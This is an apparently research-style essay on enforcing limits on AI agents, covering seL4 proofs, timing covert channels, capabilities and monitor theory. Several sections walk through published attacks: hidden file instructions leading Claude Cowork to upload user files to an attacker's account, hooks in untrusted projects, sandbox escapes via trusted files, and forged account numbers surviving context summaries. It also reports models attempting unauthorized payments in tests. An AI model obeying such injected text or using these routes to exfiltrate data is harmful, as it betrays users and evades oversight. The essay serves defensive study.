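Earlier releases fit the same pattern. seL4 (2024) describes security fixes in version 13.0.0 that affected only unverified configurations or areas, including a crash on multicore Arm machines with virtualization. seL4 (2025) reports a crash in unverified x86 virtualization, present since version 4.0.0.

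Version 17.0.0 followed later in 2026. The seL4 Foundation says its developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and, in verified configurations, audited the code that the proofs do not cover. It thanks Anthropic for reporting some of the issues.

None of these flaws contradicts a proved theorem, which would require the guarantee to fail on a machine that met all seven assumptions. The 17.0.0 audit is only weak evidence that the proved code is sound, because the auditors weren't focusing on that code. The Foundation's clean record for it since 2009 is better evidence. Proof work has also found bugs, including some fixed in 16.0.0 that people discovered while verifying the mixed-criticality version.

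*Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI system to search the Linux kernel for bugs. The search led to 59 bug reports and 33 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In eight cases the researchers demonstrated that an ordinary local user could take full control of the machine. Linux is thousands of times larger than seL4, so these counts don't compare the quality of the code, but the owner of an agent running on Linux has to trust the whole kernel.

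### Leaks through timing

The seventh assumption concerns a problem that Butler Lampson described in a 1973 note on confinement. A customer lets someone else's program work on private data and wants to be sure that it passes nothing to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages isn't enough, because the program could vary its load on the machine, and another program could read the resulting changes in speed as a code. Lampson called a route like this, which wasn't designed for communication, a covert channel.

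Modern processors have many such routes. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of two programs that have separate memory but share a cache. When the first program uses its memory, it can push some of the second program's data out of the cache. The second program's next read of that data then takes longer, which reveals something about what the first program did. This can happen by accident, or the two programs can use it to communicate.

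Rushby's condition that black perceives no change when red acts, BLACK(*t*) = BLACK(*s*), helps show why the present proofs miss timing channels. If the model leaves out the contents of the cache, the equation can hold even though black could measure a delay on a real processor. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) states that seL4's verification does not model time, so it cannot prove anything about timing channels.

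In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) propose that an operating system should protect time as it already protects memory. For each part of the processor that keeps traces of earlier work, the kernel must either give each program its own share or reset that part before another program runs.

A system can divide the large caches outside the processor core by giving programs memory that maps to different parts of the cache. This wastes some memory, because the parts have fixed, equal sizes. The small caches inside the core can't be divided this way, so the kernel has to clear them when it switches between programs. The time this takes can depend on what the last program did, so the kernel then waits until the switch has taken as long as the slowest possible one. To choose that delay, engineers need a reliable upper limit on how long a switch can take, and Sillitoe's timing analysis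 is meant to restore limits of this kind.

Ge and colleagues built this into an experimental seL4 and measured it on Arm and x86. According to Sison, it worked as far as the hardware allowed. The processors they tested had no instruction for clearing some of the state inside the core, so some channels could not be closed. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, an open RISC-V platform with the missing features. One of its instructions clears the state inside the core and then waits until a set time. The kernel can also divide the last shared cache into parts of different sizes and clear each part separately.

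Nobody has yet finished the proof that seL4 uses these features correctly. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) builds on the kernel's existing information-flow proofs, in which each group of programs has a fixed slot of processor time. In an abstract for the seL4 Foundation's September 2026 summit, Sison reports that a new approach has removed the main reason the time-protection work kept breaking the older proofs.

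Communication between programs makes this harder. Suppose the agent's partition is allowed to read a page of shared memory but not write to it. Reading the page still changes the cache, and the program at the other end could detect the change, so a one-way channel carries some information backwards. Sison's group is developing channels that prevent this. An enforcement layer will need them if it has to keep secrets from an agent it communicates with.

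The fixed time slots were also awkward in practice because, until 2026, developers had to choose one schedule and compile it into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026) announced in June that it had built and verified a way to load several schedules and switch between them. A system can now use long slots while its virtual machines start and shorter ones afterwards.

Timing leaks threaten only some of the limits. The integrity theorem doesn't depend on the seventh assumption, so the planner can't make the robot arm move faster by measuring a cache. The invoice agent's caps don't depend on that assumption either, but keeping the bank password secret does. seL4's 2025 caveats suggest that its existing x86 defences may be enough for a fixed system that runs known code, but probably not for a more dynamic one. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is highly dynamic, so its owner would do better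 to keep the password on another machine.

### What a verified program needs from the kernel

The robot arm's limiter needs its own proof, which has to rely on facts about what the kernel does when the limiter calls it. Verifiers usually write such facts as Hoare triples. The triple {*P*} *c* {*Q*} means that if *P* is true before command *c* runs, and *c* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. Suppose the limiter stores the arm's current position and then waits for a signal that a new target is ready. Its proof needs something like

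{position = *x*} *wait* {position = *x* and a signal has arrived}.

This needs a proof, even though it looks obvious, because the existing theorems show only that the kernel's code follows its formal specification. They don't show that the specification gives every call the effect described in the English manual. Sison explains that researchers verified the main message loop of the Microkit, seL4's toolkit for fixed systems, by assuming that the kernel satisfies triples like this one, which nobody had proved.

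The wait is the difficult part to verify because the call returns only after a different program sends a signal, and the kernel may handle any number of unrelated calls and interrupts in the meantime. The proof has to cover the start of the wait, every possible sequence of events in between, and the signal that ends it, and show that nothing during the wait changes the limiter's stored position. Sison found no earlier kernel verification that had done this for a call that waits on another program. By July 2026 the proofs for a few such cases were almost complete, and the group planned to cover the other calls that the Microkit uses.

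Until then, a builder could have a proved kernel and a proved limiter but no proof that the two work together. The missing facts are probably true, since engineers rely on them every day, but formal proof was meant to replace confidence based on everyday use.

### From a development board to an agent's server

The invoice agent would probably run on an x86 server with many processor cores, a fast network card and Linux. Nothing on the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations is close to that setup. The x86 entry lacks the security theorems and excludes hardware virtualization, which is needed to run Linux efficiently as a guest. The x86 virtualization code contained both the crash fixed in 2025 and the critical flaw fixed in July 2026.

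The proofs cover more on 64-bit Arm, where the verified kernel has the security theorems and supports virtual machines. If the proofs' assumptions hold, a Linux guest that runs the agent's tools could have all the flaws Zhang describes and still be confined to its partition. But the verified kernel uses only one core.

seL4 also has a version in which all the cores share one kernel. It has no proof, so it could contain the ordinary programming errors that the theorems rule out elsewhere. It may also be slow. In the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, Guangtao Zhu of UNSW reports that the lock which stops cores from interfering with one another can add about 50 per cent to the cost of critical kernel operations.

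Zhu's alternative is a multikernel, which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core. Each copy manages its own memory, so it needs no lock and stays close to the verified single-core kernel. Proofcraft is extending the proofs to a fixed arrangement of this kind. The invoice agent's ledger could then have its own core and kernel. The proofs will have to establish that no copy can write to another's memory. Moving a running program between cores also becomes harder. Riverside Research, a US non-profit, has prototyped a different design, in which one core runs the kernel for all the others.

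Devices are a further obstacle because network cards and AI accelerators normally use direct memory access. Servers have a unit called an IOMMU that restricts which memory each device can reach, but none of the verified configurations accounts for it. Heiser's group is working on a clean model of the unit. The gap matters for robots too, because the listed 64-bit Arm board, Nvidia's Jetson TX2, has a graphics processor that could run a learned planner.

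Verified drivers would remove part of that assumption. The formal methods company Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C, along with a model of the device that its engineers reconstructed from the manufacturer's datasheet. They replaced the seL4 calls with stand-ins that had minimal specifications, which is another case of the gap Sison describes. The work also relies on the datasheet, and Liam Murphy of UNSW notes that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. Murphy is instead deriving specifications from the hardware design of an open-source chip. Few buyers of commercial accelerators could do the same, because manufacturers rarely publish their designs.

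Even starting seL4 on a server takes extra work. According to Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality, server firmware leaves an x86 processor in 64-bit mode, but seL4's start-up code expects an older mode. Schwyn proposes that a separate program make the start-up decisions and give the kernel a list of its resources. This would also define more clearly the initial state that the proofs assume.

Neutrality has a commercial reason to solve these problems. The seL4 Foundation says the company is building Atoll, a cloud hosting platform on seL4 that is meant to provide proven isolation between customers' workloads on ordinary hardware. If Atoll succeeds, it would come closer to a verified agent host than anything else described here. A Neutrality employee also found the x86 crash fixed in 2025, so the company is already testing the parts of seL4 that servers need.

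An agent's owner may not have to wait for a verified server. The invoice agent's model probably runs in a provider's data centre, and its output reaches the company as text. The company could put the ledger, the supplier objects and the bank login on a small Arm or RISC-V board, and leave the agent on an ordinary Linux server. The proofs would then need to cover only the board, including its network driver. This is the arrangement Rushby started from, with separate computers joined by cables. The board would protect the payments but not the files on the server. A robot builder could likewise give the limiter its own processor and memory, which the planner's accelerator could not reach.

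### Known assumptions and unknown ones

People who work on seL4 reply to critics that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because a complete list of them reduces what people must trust from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces. An unverified kernel also depends on correct hardware, start-up code and devices, and on all the rest of its code. Further proofs can shorten the list. Other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, and the seL4 team once proved that an earlier version of its start-up code matched a detailed specification.

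The 2026 fixes support much of this reply. The flaws in verified configurations were in places the project had already named, and auditors can closely examine a few hundred lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of start-up code. But naming an assumption doesn't show that it holds. The project says its low-level code, including cache handling, has been thoroughly reviewed by hand, yet the cache crash was in every version before 16.0.0.

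The reply is also much stronger for some machines than for others. On a single-core Arm board with no unchecked devices, an owner has only a short list of things to examine. On a many-core x86 server with Linux guests, most of the kernel features the agent needs have no proof. An owner who runs seL4 on that server still benefits from a small, carefully designed kernel, but can't cite the theorems as a reason to trust it with a more capable model.

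## Can harm pass through the channels that are allowed?

The invoice agent could tell one supplier what another charges even if every proof holds, the processor has no timing leaks, and the agent can affect the outside world only through its payment objects and a mail tool. Answering suppliers is part of its job, so the boundary would allow the message while working as its builders intended.

Published failures of this sort fall into five kinds. The table gives a rough assessment of how each defence would affect each kind. "Narrows" means the defence closes some harmful routes or limits what can pass along them.

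| What goes wrong | Object capabilities | Verified kernel | Tracking where data came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| An allowed address offers unintended functions | narrows | no effect | narrows |
| A tool uses its own authority for the wrong party | prevents, if callers pass references | no effect | narrows |
| A program outside trusts files from inside or from a stranger | narrows | narrows, if that program moves inside | narrows |
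| A summary changes the record of what the user authorized | prevents, if the references predate the summary | no effect | narrows |
| Someone persuades a person with authority | limits the damage | no effect | helps the person judge |

### An allowed address with too many functions

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a folder the user selects and runs code in a virtual machine. The machine's network filter lets traffic out only to listed domains. The list had to include the domain of Anthropic's API, through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it.

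Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published on 14 January, describes a way around the list of allowed domains that the security firm PromptArmor had found. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload the user's files to Anthropic, so they arrived in the attacker's account. The filter let the files through because Anthropic's domain was on the list. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* adds that the attack needed no human approval and worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. It also reports PromptArmor's allegation that Anthropic had known of the underlying flaw from its chat product and had not fixed it.

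Anthropic then put a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to the API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It has to be inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Anthropic had thought of the list of allowed domains as a filter on destinations, and now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain authorizes every function the agent can reach there.

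This lesson qualifies some researchers' advice to check where data is going rather than what it contains. *The Framing Gap* (2026) argues that an attacker can get a secret past a content check by encoding it, but can't get past a list of allowed destinations by rewording anything. *Environment Steering* (2026) considers such a list sufficient if the user's task names the destination. In the Cowork case the domain was genuine, so both arguments work only if "destination" means the account that receives the data.

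Advocates of object capabilities would reply that the agent should never have had access to a whole domain. The harness could have given it an object that sends prompts under the user's own session, with no upload function and no field for a key. That would have prevented this theft, and Anthropic's token check achieves something similar. But even a narrow object can carry a secret out in the text it sends. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) tested a broker that works out exactly which file, program or address each request will affect before allowing it. Two of 74 attacks succeeded, both by encoding a secret in traffic to an allowed address. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks* describes similar leaks through GitHub and other approved tools.

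A verified kernel could ensure that no traffic bypasses the proxy, but it would still deliver stolen files sent through it. People who favour kernels can reply that Rushby's design leaves a small censor on each route to judge what passes. Cowork's filter was such a censor, and it checked the wrong thing. Data labels could have stopped the upload because the key came from an untrusted file, provided that the policy treated the key as part of the recipient's identity.

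### A tool that doesn't check whom it is acting for

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because it used its own permission to carry out a customer's request. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines whether software for building agents allows the same mistake. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. For tool calls requested by the model, the audit examined whether ordinary code checks the actual argument values against a policy before the tool runs.

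By default, none of them does. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", but it has nothing to do with object capabilities. LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action an agent can take, but forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies. An attacker's account number has the right form, so these checks accept it.

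Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem on a mock shop by sending LangChain a fixed request, in place of a compromised model's output, to change the account that receives the shop's earnings. LangChain made the change. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, blocked the same request because the new account wasn't on a list that the operator had written and the model couldn't influence. ScopeGate also enforces a maximum amount and refuses any call that causes an error. It blocked 48 prepared attacks. It also blocked 29 unauthorized requests from a model that was told the reason for each refusal and could try again.

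In these tests, a single author evaluated their own design. The tests also revealed a bug in an early version of ScopeGate, which accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because a simple check for amounts above the maximum doesn't catch it. A proof that every accepted amount lies between zero and the maximum should expose this kind of mistake, if it models such values.

The toolkits leave this check to developers, so the audit doesn't reveal a hidden flaw in them. How much the default matters depends partly on the model. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in 60 per cent of trials on average, compared with 19 per cent for the 15 flagship models. The test counted attempts, and no real money moved. Still, a company that automates a lot of routine work may well choose a cheap model.

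Capabilities prevent this confusion if the caller passes a reference to the account instead of its number, as the supplier objects require. In a small test by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Data labels can also expose the attacker's account number by showing that it came from an email. A kernel can't detect that a request would pay the wrong account, because it handles the request like any other message on a permitted channel.

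A tool is harder to constrain when it needs its authority and also has to report back to the agent. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent working on a fluid-flow simulator. The compiler must read some proprietary files to build the program, but the agent must not read them because whatever it reads leaves the machine. The agent also runs the compiler and reads its output, which makes the compiler "a reader by proxy".

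Roy considers SELinux, a part of the Linux kernel that can allow or deny access to a file based on which program is opening it. With the right policy, the kernel would let the compiler open the files but stop the agent from opening them. An administrator would have to install the policy, and it still wouldn't control how much of a file the compiler prints.

A kernel's defenders could add a censor. Roy describes something close to this, a broker under a separate account that holds the files, runs the build and filters the reply. If the broker returns the compiler's error messages, they can contain lines from a protected file, but if it reports only success or failure, the agent can't use those messages to correct its work. Wrapping the compiler in a capability object or labelling its output would leave the same choice.

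### Files that other programs trust

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloads someone else's project to review it. The project includes a settings file with a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Better training couldn't have prevented this because the model wasn't involved.

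Anthropic fixed this by not reading a project's settings until the user accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat local files and connections at start-up like requests from the internet. Check Point, a security company, has described two Claude Code flaws that follow the same pattern, where opening an untrusted project could run hidden commands or expose the user's API key.

Files can also carry harm from an agent in a sandbox to programs outside it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports flaws in four coding tools, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity. Most of the attacks left the sandbox intact. The agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, such as a task file for the code editor, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. The invoice agent could do similar harm if it wrote a list of payments due and the company's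 accounting program paid everything on the list each night, because the payment objects' caps would not apply to those payments.

Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for this problem. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google judged its two Antigravity flaws hard to exploit and did not patch them. The attacks require a developer to trust a poisoned project, but that is little reassurance because developers open other people's code all the time.

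Miller's rule of loader isolation would have made the stranger's hook harmless, because code from the project would start with only the references the harness supplied. That works only if the program loading the code follows the rule, and ordinary editors and version-control tools don't. Commey's broker instead prompts a person before the agent writes files that other tools are known to execute. This depends on a correct list of those files, which is difficult to make. Commey found eight flaws in the broker while building it, seven of which came from checking a name that could lead to a different object.

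A separation kernel treats a shared folder as a configured channel, so it does not stop a program outside the agent's partition from trusting what is in the folder. Its supporters would put the editor's helper programs inside the partition, where a bad file could harm only that partition. Cohen and colleagues likewise advise running such helpers under the same restrictions as the agent. They also recommend recording whether each file came from the user, the downloaded project or the agent. This extends data-origin tracking to a whole computer, which requires that the record stay with the file after the file leaves the harness and that other programs check it.

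### When a summary passes for the user's words

Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction when its harness summarized a long conversation. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines a less obvious problem, in which the summary attributes other people's words to the user. Some enforcement layers, including Progent, work out what an agent may do from the latest user message. Claude Code and Codex insert the summary into the conversation as a user message, and did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions the researchers recorded. The enforcement layer then treats the summary as the user's request, even though a model wrote it and it may repeat text from an attacker.

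In one test, a user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, from an attacker, stated a different account number as plain information. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent drew its policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases. When Progent drew the policy from the user's own words, the policy never allowed that payment. An agent working under the summary's policy completed the transfer in 33 of 80 runs.

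Progent normally derives its policy once per session. Fei and colleagues made only one change, which was to derive a new policy for each request, because an agent with a fixed policy completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 without one. A fixed policy avoids the problem with summaries but poorly suits an assistant that receives new requests all day.

A better summary wouldn't solve this. The newer models marked nearly every injected instruction as suspicious, but rarely marked a false account number that looked like ordinary data. Fei and colleagues prove that any checker which sees only text has this limit. Let *g* be the probability that the checker allows a payment to the account in a record when a genuine sender wrote the record, and *a* the probability when an attacker wrote it. Then

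*g* − *a* ≤ *d*,

where *d* measures how far apart the two kinds of text are: it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event. The checker's decision depends only on the text, so it can't separate the two cases better than the best possible test on that text. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, *d* is zero, and the checker must accept both equally often or refuse both equally often.

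The proposed remedy lets the agent keep reading the summary but gives the enforcement layer the user's messages word for word, each with a cryptographic tag that the harness attached when the message arrived. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the layer permits nothing. With this remedy, no attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs, compared with seven without it. OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex in October 2026 so that its reviewing model attributes summaries to the assistant.

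Object capabilities avoid the problem if the references already exist, because compaction can't add an entry to the table of suppliers that the harness keeps outside the conversation. But if the harness reads the summary to decide which new references to grant, the same error returns. A verified kernel can't determine who wrote a sentence, though it could protect the tagged messages and their keys from the agent.

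CaMeL, which attaches authority to values instead of deriving it from the request, let through 3 of 36 attacks after compaction. That is a much better result than Progent's, but it depends on the initial labels being correct. Narisetty and colleagues argue that everyone must trust how these labels are assigned, yet designers specify this step least. Even Fei and colleagues' remedy treats text that a user pastes into a message as the user's own.

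### Persuading a person with authority

The invoice agent can't edit the supplier list, but it can write to the finance manager, who can edit it. A forged letter could lead the agent to mistakenly report that Harbour Paper has changed banks. If the manager then updates the list, all later payments to the false account will pass every check. Anthropic's phishing exercise likewise relied on an employee who had legitimate access to the credentials.

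Asking for approval before each action gives limited protection, since people tire of reading the requests. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, although most were probably harmless. Narisetty and colleagues add that an attack may need no tool call, because a misleading summary can lead the reader to act on it. CaMeL's stated aims exclude such harms.

None of the three defences can stop a person from believing a false statement. Supporters of data labels can reply that their systems require people to answer fewer questions and can show that the new account number came from an outside letter, which gives the manager a reason to phone Harbour Paper. Supporters of capabilities would limit what one mistaken approval can do. Commey's broker ties each approval to one request and one object and lets the agent use it only once, though Commey excludes the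 case where a false description has persuaded the reviewer. A kernel could keep the approval screen in a partition that the agent can't alter, so that the manager at least sees the real request.

Another option is to take the decision away from the user. Anthropic argues that when users lack the expertise to judge an exception, an administrator should set a boundary that always applies. In Cowork's first design, no component had the authority to let the agent run anything outside the virtual machine, so the agent couldn't persuade anyone to allow it. This kind of design also prevents users from approving harmless exceptions.

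## Can the limits that matter be written as enforceable rules?

An administrator who sets a boundary for everyone has to express it as a rule that ordinary code can check. Some rules are mathematically impossible for such code to check. Others are easy to check, but only if the code has a reliable source for some fact about the world.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program one step at a time and can stop it before its next step. Firewalls, operating-system kernels and most checks on tool calls work roughly like this. The monitor has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

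Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Write σ for a run of the program and σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps. A rule is a safety property if

σ breaks the rule ⇒ for some *i*, every run that begins with σ[..*i*] breaks the rule.

Each violation of such a rule happens at a definite point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. For example, the invoice agent breaks its daily cap once the day's payments pass €20,000, so the monitor has to stop the agent just before it makes the payment that would exceed the cap.

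The rule "every supplier who delivers eventually gets paid" is never definitely broken at any particular moment, because however long a supplier has waited, the money could still arrive tomorrow. Rules that require something good to happen eventually are called liveness properties. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else until it has served the customer. But the seller can stop working, and halting it doesn't produce the service.

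A deadline turns an obligation to pay into a safety property, because "pay within 30 days" is violated at a definite moment. But the monitor still can't enforce it, since the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the agent. Schneider noticed the same problem with a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passage of time.

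Secrecy fails for a different reason. Suppose the invoice agent must not reveal Harbour Paper's prices to a rival supplier, and it writes to the rival that it can't pay more than €4.10 a box. If the figure came from Harbour Paper's invoice, the agent has leaked a price. If it came from the manager's budget, it hasn't, although the email is the same. What matters is whether the agent would have written something else if Harbour Paper had charged a different price. The rule is therefore about pairs of runs:

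if σ and τ differ only in the secret, the rival receives the same messages in both.

A monitor can examine only one run, but some rules are about whole sets of runs. Clarkson and Schneider later named these rules "hyperproperties". Halting a run can even leak information that the rule was meant to keep secret. If a layer blocked only emails that stated the true price, a missing reply would reveal something about that price.

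A proof can establish secrecy because it covers every possible run in advance, as seL4's confidentiality theorem does. A monitor has to enforce a stricter rule instead. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This is a safety property and it stops the leak, but it also blocks every harmless message after that point. The labels in FIDES work similarly but are more selective. Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences of this general type and rated all seven as covering actions but only three as fully covering secrecy, as the theory would predict.

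Later researchers proposed a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold back an action or insert one on the program's behalf. They proved that it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must have an entry in the accounts. A run that stops between the payment and the entry breaks this rule, although writing the entry would have repaired it. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't make it write the entry once the payment has gone through. An edit automaton can hold the payment until the agent submits the entry and then release both, or it can write the entry itself.

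Enforcement layers for agents can often do this, because the harness runs the tools. If the agent had not paid a supplier by day 29, a harness with its own access to the bank could make the payment that day, provided there was money in the account. But the harness can insert only actions it can carry out, so it can't make a supplier deliver paper. Holding back a payment also fails if the agent needs the bank's receipt number to write the entry.

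### Whether a permission can spread

Some limits concern who could ever obtain a permission. Suppose the invoice agent can start sub-agents and pass rights to them. Its owner might want to know whether any sub-agent could ever gain the right to edit the supplier list. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can answer this kind of question for every system.

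The model consists of an access matrix, which is a table of who may do what to which object, and a list of commands that change it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, carries out a fixed series of operations. These operations can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a program or an object. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it before.

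The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that moves along the tape.

- Each cell of the tape becomes a program in the matrix, and each program "owns" the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- A right that a program holds over itself records the symbol in its cell. A further right marks where the head is and what state the machine is in.
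- Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that checks a few of these rights and replaces them with others.

The right that represents the machine's final state then appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. Predicting every leak would therefore require predicting whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program can do.

This result shows that designers can write rules that make the question undecidable, which Miller and Shapiro call "depressingly easy" in *Paradigm Regained*. They point out that it doesn't make the question undecidable for every system, though people often overstate the result. Harrison and colleagues similarly concluded that people who verify operating systems have to work on restricted or individual cases.

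They also found a restricted case with an answer. If each command performs only one operation, a program can always determine whether a right can leak. Commands can check that a right is present but not that it is absent, so deleting a right never helps to cause a leak. Newly created objects hardly help either, because existing ones can take their place. The shortest route to a leak therefore consists almost entirely of adding rights to cells that lack them. With *g* kinds of right, *s* programs and *o* objects, that takes no more than

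*g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1

commands. For 3 rights, 10 programs and 100 objects the limit is 3,334, so a search has an end. But real systems rarely fit this restriction, since even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. If a system has no commands that create things, the question also has an answer, but finding it may take impractically long.

Some capability systems avoid the problem by using simpler rules. In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone described seL4's access control with one such set of rules, the take-grant model, and gave a machine-checked proof that the question is decidable for that model. According to seL4's proof repository, the model has no formal connection to the kernel's code. A separate proof in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* does apply to the C code and covers authority confinement, which means that programs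 can't pass on authority without explicit authority to do so.

An agent's owner can therefore choose delegation rules that make the question answerable. CapScope's fixed ceiling makes the question easy to answer, because no sub-agent can ever receive a permission outside it. If a policy engine lets administrators write arbitrary conditions for granting rights, they may be unable to work out what they have allowed.

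Even a correct answer depends on whom the owner trusts. The finance manager can give anyone the right to edit the supplier list, so a simple test would always find a leak. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing such trusted people from the matrix before running the test. A result of "no leak" then holds only if nobody persuades the manager to grant the right, for example with a forged letter about a new bank account.

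### Boebert's objection to capabilities

In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that a plain capability machine can't enforce military secrecy rules. Under those rules, a program with a high clearance may read less secret material but may not write to it, because it could copy secrets there.

Suppose a low-clearance program has a capability to write to an area of low-security memory, and a high-clearance program has a capability to read the same area. The machine permits the low program to store its write capability in that memory. It also permits the high program to read out that capability and use it to write secrets where the low program will find them.

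Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's argument assumes capabilities can go wherever data can. In most capability systems, the kernel or programming language treats reading data and reading a capability as separate operations that need separate permissions. The high program can then have permission to read data from the low memory but not capabilities. They accept that Boebert's result holds for systems that don't separate the two. The main examples are systems in which a capability is just a string of bits, and designers have found ways to avoid the problem in some of those too.

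Miller and Shapiro add a one-way channel built from ordinary objects. The low program holds an object that accepts and stores an integer, and the high program holds another that returns the latest integer. A diagram of who holds which reference suggests that a capability might get through, and only the objects' few lines of code rule this out. Boebert wrote in 2003 that the original paper was "no more than an offhand remark" and deferred to a later one by Kain and Landwehr. According to Miller and Shapiro, that paper supports the claim only by citing Boebert.

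These replies answer the argument as a general claim about capability systems, but many tools for agents fall under the exception. An access token that one agent pastes into a shared document is exposed in the same way as the capability in Boebert's low memory. One remedy is to bind each token to one agent and session, as AgentCap does. Another is to keep references in a table outside the conversation.

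### Three rules about spending

Suppose a company has an agent that buys small office supplies, and gives it the rule "at most €500 a day to listed payees". If *L* is the list, *t* the amount spent so far that day and *x* the amount of a new payment to payee *p*, the enforcement layer allows the payment when

*p* ∈ *L*, *x* > 0 and *t* + *x* ≤ 500,

and then adds *x* to *t*. This is a safety property, and a few lines of code can enforce it. The details still matter. Without the condition *x* > 0, a "payment" of −€400 would make room for one of €900. The agent could also spend €500 just before midnight and another €500 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent that, but the layer would have to store the time and amount of each recent payment instead of a single total.

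The company then starts a second copy of the agent, with its own counter. Both counters work correctly, but together the agents can spend €1,000 a day. In Schneider's theory, monitors that run side by side enforce all their separate rules at once. Here those rules are *t*₁ ≤ 500 and *t*₂ ≤ 500, which don't guarantee that *t*₁ + *t*₂ ≤ 500. Schneider recommends a separate monitor for each machine when each rule concerns events on only one machine, but a company-wide cap concerns events on both. In the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta makes the same point about verified software in general, that every component can behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable.

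The company could use one counter for both agents, which enforces the rule exactly, but neither agent can pay anyone when the counter is unreachable. It could instead give each agent €250, which needs no communication but stops one agent from making a €300 purchase on a day when the other spends nothing. As a compromise, it could let one agent transfer part of its unused allowance to the other, as long as the software subtracts the amount from the first agent's allowance before adding it to the second's.

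Rules for agents that start sub-agents need the same care. By itself, AgentCap's rule that a delegated budget can't exceed the original would let an agent with ten calls give ten to each of five sub-agents. To keep the total at ten, the system also has to count every call against a shared budget or divide the budget among the sub-agents.

The second rule is "pay only for goods that arrived". Its logic is even simpler, because the layer only has to refuse payment for an order until it has a record of the delivery. But the layer can't observe the delivery, so another system has to supply that record. If the agent creates the record from an emailed claim that the paper has arrived, the limit depends on the model again. A barcode scanner in the warehouse is a better source if the agent can't write to its database. Even then, a scan shows only that a labelled box arrived. The box may be half empty,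 so someone in the warehouse has to open it and count the contents.

The third rule is "do not deceive the supplier". If the agent writes "We will pay you on Friday", whether this is deceptive depends on what the company plans to do and what the agent has been told, and the text is the same either way. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from the properties their method can prove because a check at the boundary covers actions, arguments and recorded state, but not the meaning of a sentence.

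A company can enforce a narrower rule instead. The harness could let the agent announce payments only through a fixed message, such as "We paid invoice 1042 on 3 March", and fill in the number and date from the ledger. Those announcements would be as accurate as the ledger. But the agent also has to discuss late deliveries and negotiate prices, which it can't do with fixed messages. It can also mislead a supplier using only true statements.

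*APEX* (2026) describes a system that checks each outside effect against the user's request, and it acknowledges a similar limit. In its example, a user authorizes an agent to reply to an email using the email thread, and an attacker controls only what the reply says. The result can be harmful even though the user authorized both the action and its source of information. *APEX* treats this as a gap in the user's own authorization and leaves it to a separate policy for the task.

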